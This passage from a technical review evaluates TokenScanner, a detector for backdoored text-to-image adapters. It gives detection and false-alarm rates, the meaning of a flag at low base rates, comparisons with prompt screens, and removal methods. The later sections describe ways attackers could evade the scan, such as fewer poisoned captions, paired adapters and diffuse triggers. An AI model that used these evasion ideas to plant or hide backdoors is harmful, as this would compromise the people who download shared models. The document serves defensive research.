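The program detected 96.55% of the backdoored adapters and flagged 10.95% of the public ones, with an AUC of 0.96. The 90th-percentile threshold should produce a false alarm rate near 10%. In 99.4% of cases, the five top-ranked tokens included a true trigger token. For triggers of several tokens, finding any one of them counted.

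These rates come from 840 adapters, but each setting used only five or six triggers, so the test covers at most 39 combinations of attack and trigger. The program could perform differently on other kinds of triggers.

To check whether the program merely recognized the researchers' training settings, Liu and Zhang trained 120 benign adapters using six of the seven attack settings, but without the backdoor. They excluded the seventh, PoisonLoRA's edited copies, because those have no training run to imitate. The program flagged none of the 120. The higher flagging rate on public adapters probably reflects their greater variety, though nobody has confirmed that all 840 are clean.

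VillanDiffusion accounts for 24 of the 29 missed adapters. Liu and Zhang could catch all VillanDiffusion adapters by scoring a file on its largest token response instead of the ratio. They kept the ratio because VillanDiffusion used far more training data than the public adapters did, and more data raises all the responses, so the alternative score might only have detected the size of the training set.

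The program caught 95.0% of backdoored adapters with one template, but only 58.6% without templates. Changing the number of top tokens from five to three or eight made little difference, with detection rates of 92.6% and 94.6% respectively.

### What a flag means

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose one adapter in 1,000 is backdoored. The chance that a flagged adapter is backdoored is then

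(0.9655 × 0.001) / (0.9655 × 0.001 + 0.1095 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0087

or less than 1%. Among 100,000 adapters, the program would flag about 97 of the 100 backdoored ones and about 10,900 clean ones. A site that deleted every flagged file would remove more than a tenth of its honest adapters. Raising the threshold to the 95th percentile lowers detection to 84.3% and false alarms to 5.2%, but still only 1.6% of flagged files would be backdoored.

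A clean result is more informative. Under the same assumption, an adapter that passes has about a 1 in 26,000 chance of being backdoored, provided the attack is a kind the program can detect.

The list of suggested triggers makes the flags more useful because a tester can try five words instead of 49,408. Suppose, using invented rates, that this second test confirms 90% of the real backdoors and clears 99% of the false alarms. About 87 backdoored and 109 clean adapters would remain flagged, raising the backdoored share from under 1% to 44%. Liu and Zhang show pictures for selected candidates and report that most pieces and close relatives of a trigger can also produce the target, but they do not measure how well the two steps work together.

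The tester should try each word with and without the adapter's activation word, because the activation word could strengthen or weaken PoisonLoRA's hidden behaviour. Testing five words, with ten pictures for each condition, takes 100 pictures per flagged adapter. At 2.9 seconds per picture, one processor would need about 37 days to test the roughly 11,000 flagged files in the example, which is manageable for a large site.

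Software can do much of the image checking if the target is known. When Chen and colleagues compared their automatic judges with human labels on 500 images, the judges found 86% of sexual images and 96–99% of links, logos and bloody images, with false alarm rates of 0–2%. But a site checking an unknown file does not know the target. *Beyond the Prompt* (Zheng and Fang, 2026) describes EmbGA, a program that could help by searching for words that describe what a set of pictures shows but their prompt omits. It repeatedly blends candidate vectors and moves them toward random words in the vocabulary, keeping those that match the pictures best.

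A person still has to compare the result with the adapter's page. If the top-ranked word is the advertised activation word and the pictures show the advertised subject, the flag was a false alarm. If an unlisted word reliably adds a web link, the site has good reason to remove the file.

### Checking prompts as people type them

Most earlier defences for image generators check prompts, and many rely on a trigger's tendency to dominate the picture. NaviT2I masks each word of a prompt in turn and measures how much the network's internal activations change. Masking a trigger should change them far more than masking an ordinary word. GrainPS checks whether words that name objects keep their normal meaning in the cross-attention layers, since a trigger that turns a car into a cat interferes with the meaning of "car".

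Other screens examine attention more directly. T2IShield looks for attention maps that are unusually alike across a prompt's words. DAA tracks how attention changes from one denoising step to the next, and SET rescales the cross-attention and measures how the model responds. UFID and BlackMirror need only the finished pictures, so they also work on a generator whose weights are secret. UFID checks how consistent the pictures are, and BlackMirror looks for mismatches between prompt and picture.

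Liu and Zhang also adapted TokenScanner to this task. The program scores each word in a prompt and flags the prompt if the highest score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores from 1,000 ordinary prompts. For a complete checkpoint, it obtains ΔW by subtracting the weights of the matching clean base model, so the user needs to know which model that is.

They compared this version with five other detectors in 15 settings drawn from ten attacks, including EvilEdit and the personalization attack by Huang and colleagues. Each setting had 500 triggered and 500 ordinary prompts. The table gives the averages and the detection rates for three adapter attacks.

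| Method | Average detection | Average false alarms | MasqLoRA, objects | MasqLoRA, styles | PoisonLoRA, trained copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenScanner | 95.9% | 3.7% | 69.0% | 75.6% | 100% |
| NaviT2I | 68.1% | 10.3% | 52.4% | 94.6% | 4.2% |
| SET | 52.2% | 8.4% | 17.8% | 23.6% | 33.6% |
| GrainPS | 36.9% | 11.1% | 12.4% | 89.0% | 35.0% |
| DAA-S | 18.0% | 5.4% | 5.8% | 10.6% | 0.2% |
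| DAA-I | 11.2% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 8.2% | 4.6% |

TokenScanner has the best averages, but its developers ran the comparison, and the rivals might do better if their own developers set them up. The choice of thresholds doesn't explain the whole gap, because TokenScanner also has a higher average AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold (0.993, compared with 0.868 for NaviT2I). Both methods caught every triggered prompt for Huang and colleagues' attack. NaviT2I and GrainPS did better than TokenScanner on MasqLoRA's style adapters.

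TokenScanner's file check caught every MasqLoRA adapter, but its prompt check caught only 69% and 76% of MasqLoRA's triggered prompts. The file check compares an adapter with benign ones, while the prompt check has to distinguish a triggered prompt from ordinary prompts for the same adapter. Those ordinary prompts contained the activation word, which also produces a strong response, so the trigger stood out less.

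NaviT2I's near-total failure on PoisonLoRA's trained copies is probably due to their targets. A logo or link occupies a small part of the picture and leaves the rest intact, so the trigger need not dominate. When Liu and Zhang used NaviT2I and GrainPS to judge files, the two methods caught only 1.7% and 3.3% of the trained copies, even with prompts that contained the true trigger.

TokenScanner checks a prompt in about a thousandth of a second on a consumer graphics card, so speed is not an obstacle. False alarms matter more, because at a rate of 3.65% an online generator would reject about one ordinary prompt in 27. It might do better to send flagged prompts for a closer check of the finished picture.

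### What TokenScanner could miss

One trigger that Liu and Zhang tested defeated the file check's default settings. They tried the check on Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, two newer generators with transformer networks, using two triggers each for PoisonLoRA's edited copies and for one version of Rickrolling. At a 10% false alarm rate, the check caught all the adapters except those with a trigger made up of letters, a symbol and digits. That trigger raised the scores of more than 900 related tokens, so the top five hardly stood out from the top 20.

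Comparing the top 1,000 tokens with the top 4,000 restored the detection rate to 100%. But Liu and Zhang already knew that the adapters were backdoored when they looked for a better setting. A site could run the check with both settings, but this would produce more false alarms. If each setting flagged a different 10% of clean adapters, the site would wrongly flag 20% of them.

The strongest results come from tests that did not include SDXL or FLUX, the most common base models in the survey by Africa and colleagues, so they cover a small part of what creators now upload. Tests on Hunyuan-DiT and SANA suggest that the signal carries over to newer designs, but they covered only a few triggers.

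They also did not test attackers who know about the scan and try to avoid it. In their experiment, a trigger ranked lower when fewer training captions contained it, which suggests one weakness. Using fewer such captions may also weaken the backdoor, but nobody has measured whether an attacker could hide the response and still produce the target reliably. The scan also inserts one token at a time, so it might miss a backdoor that responds only to a combination of ordinary words.

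Liu and Zhang also did not test pairs of adapters that act only when loaded together, which are a more basic problem for TokenScanner. Such a pair has no trigger word for the scan to find. Its hidden corrections are in the feed-forward layers, but TokenScanner reads only the text encoder and the cross-attention keys and values, so scanning both adapters together would not help either. For textual inversion files and complete models with an added token, comparing the vocabulary with the original is still the simpler check.

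### Removing a backdoor

Unloading a backdoored adapter removes the backdoor. If the adapter has been merged into a checkpoint, a user who still has the adapter file can subtract its weight changes. Removal is harder if the user has only the merged checkpoint or wants to keep the advertised style.

Existing removal tools offer little help against backdoors triggered by words. Liu and Zhang write that Elijah, TERD and Diff-Cleanse mainly deal with triggers in an image or in the starting noise, and do not apply directly to words. Neither Liu and Zhang nor Chen and colleagues test a way to remove a word-triggered backdoor from an image adapter while keeping the adapter's style.

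Retraining is the most promising option once someone knows the trigger. Zhai and colleagues' remedy for checkpoints is to train on normal pictures with the trigger in their captions. This becomes more practical if a scan can suggest the trigger. The same method might work on an adapter, using pictures the adapter generates as examples of the style to preserve.

Someone could also edit the weights directly. If h is the trigger's text vector, the change

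ΔW′ = ΔW − (ΔW·h)hᵀ/‖h‖²

makes the adapter's response to h exactly zero, and the result still fits in a LoRA file of the same rank. Other words lose part of their response in proportion to their overlap with the trigger. For an unrelated secret word, the loss would be small. For "cool car", the edit could remove much of what the adapter has learned about "car". It also would not repair a changed text encoder, and the trigger's vector varies with the surrounding words, so some of the response could remain in real prompts. *LoRAShield* makes a related edit, but its developers did not test it on backdoors.

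Lelle found that a backdoor in a language model can depend heavily on a few layers. Overriding the activations of one type of feed-forward matrix in the middle and later layers reduced the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%. Doing the same to the value matrices had no meaningful effect. If backdoors in image adapters are similarly concentrated, someone could remove only the affected part, though many of these adapters have no feed-forward weights to remove.

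After any repair, the user needs to generate pictures with the trigger and its close variants, which can often activate the backdoor too. Scanning the file again is not enough, because the edit above removes the response that TokenScanner measures, so it could lower the score without fully removing the behaviour.
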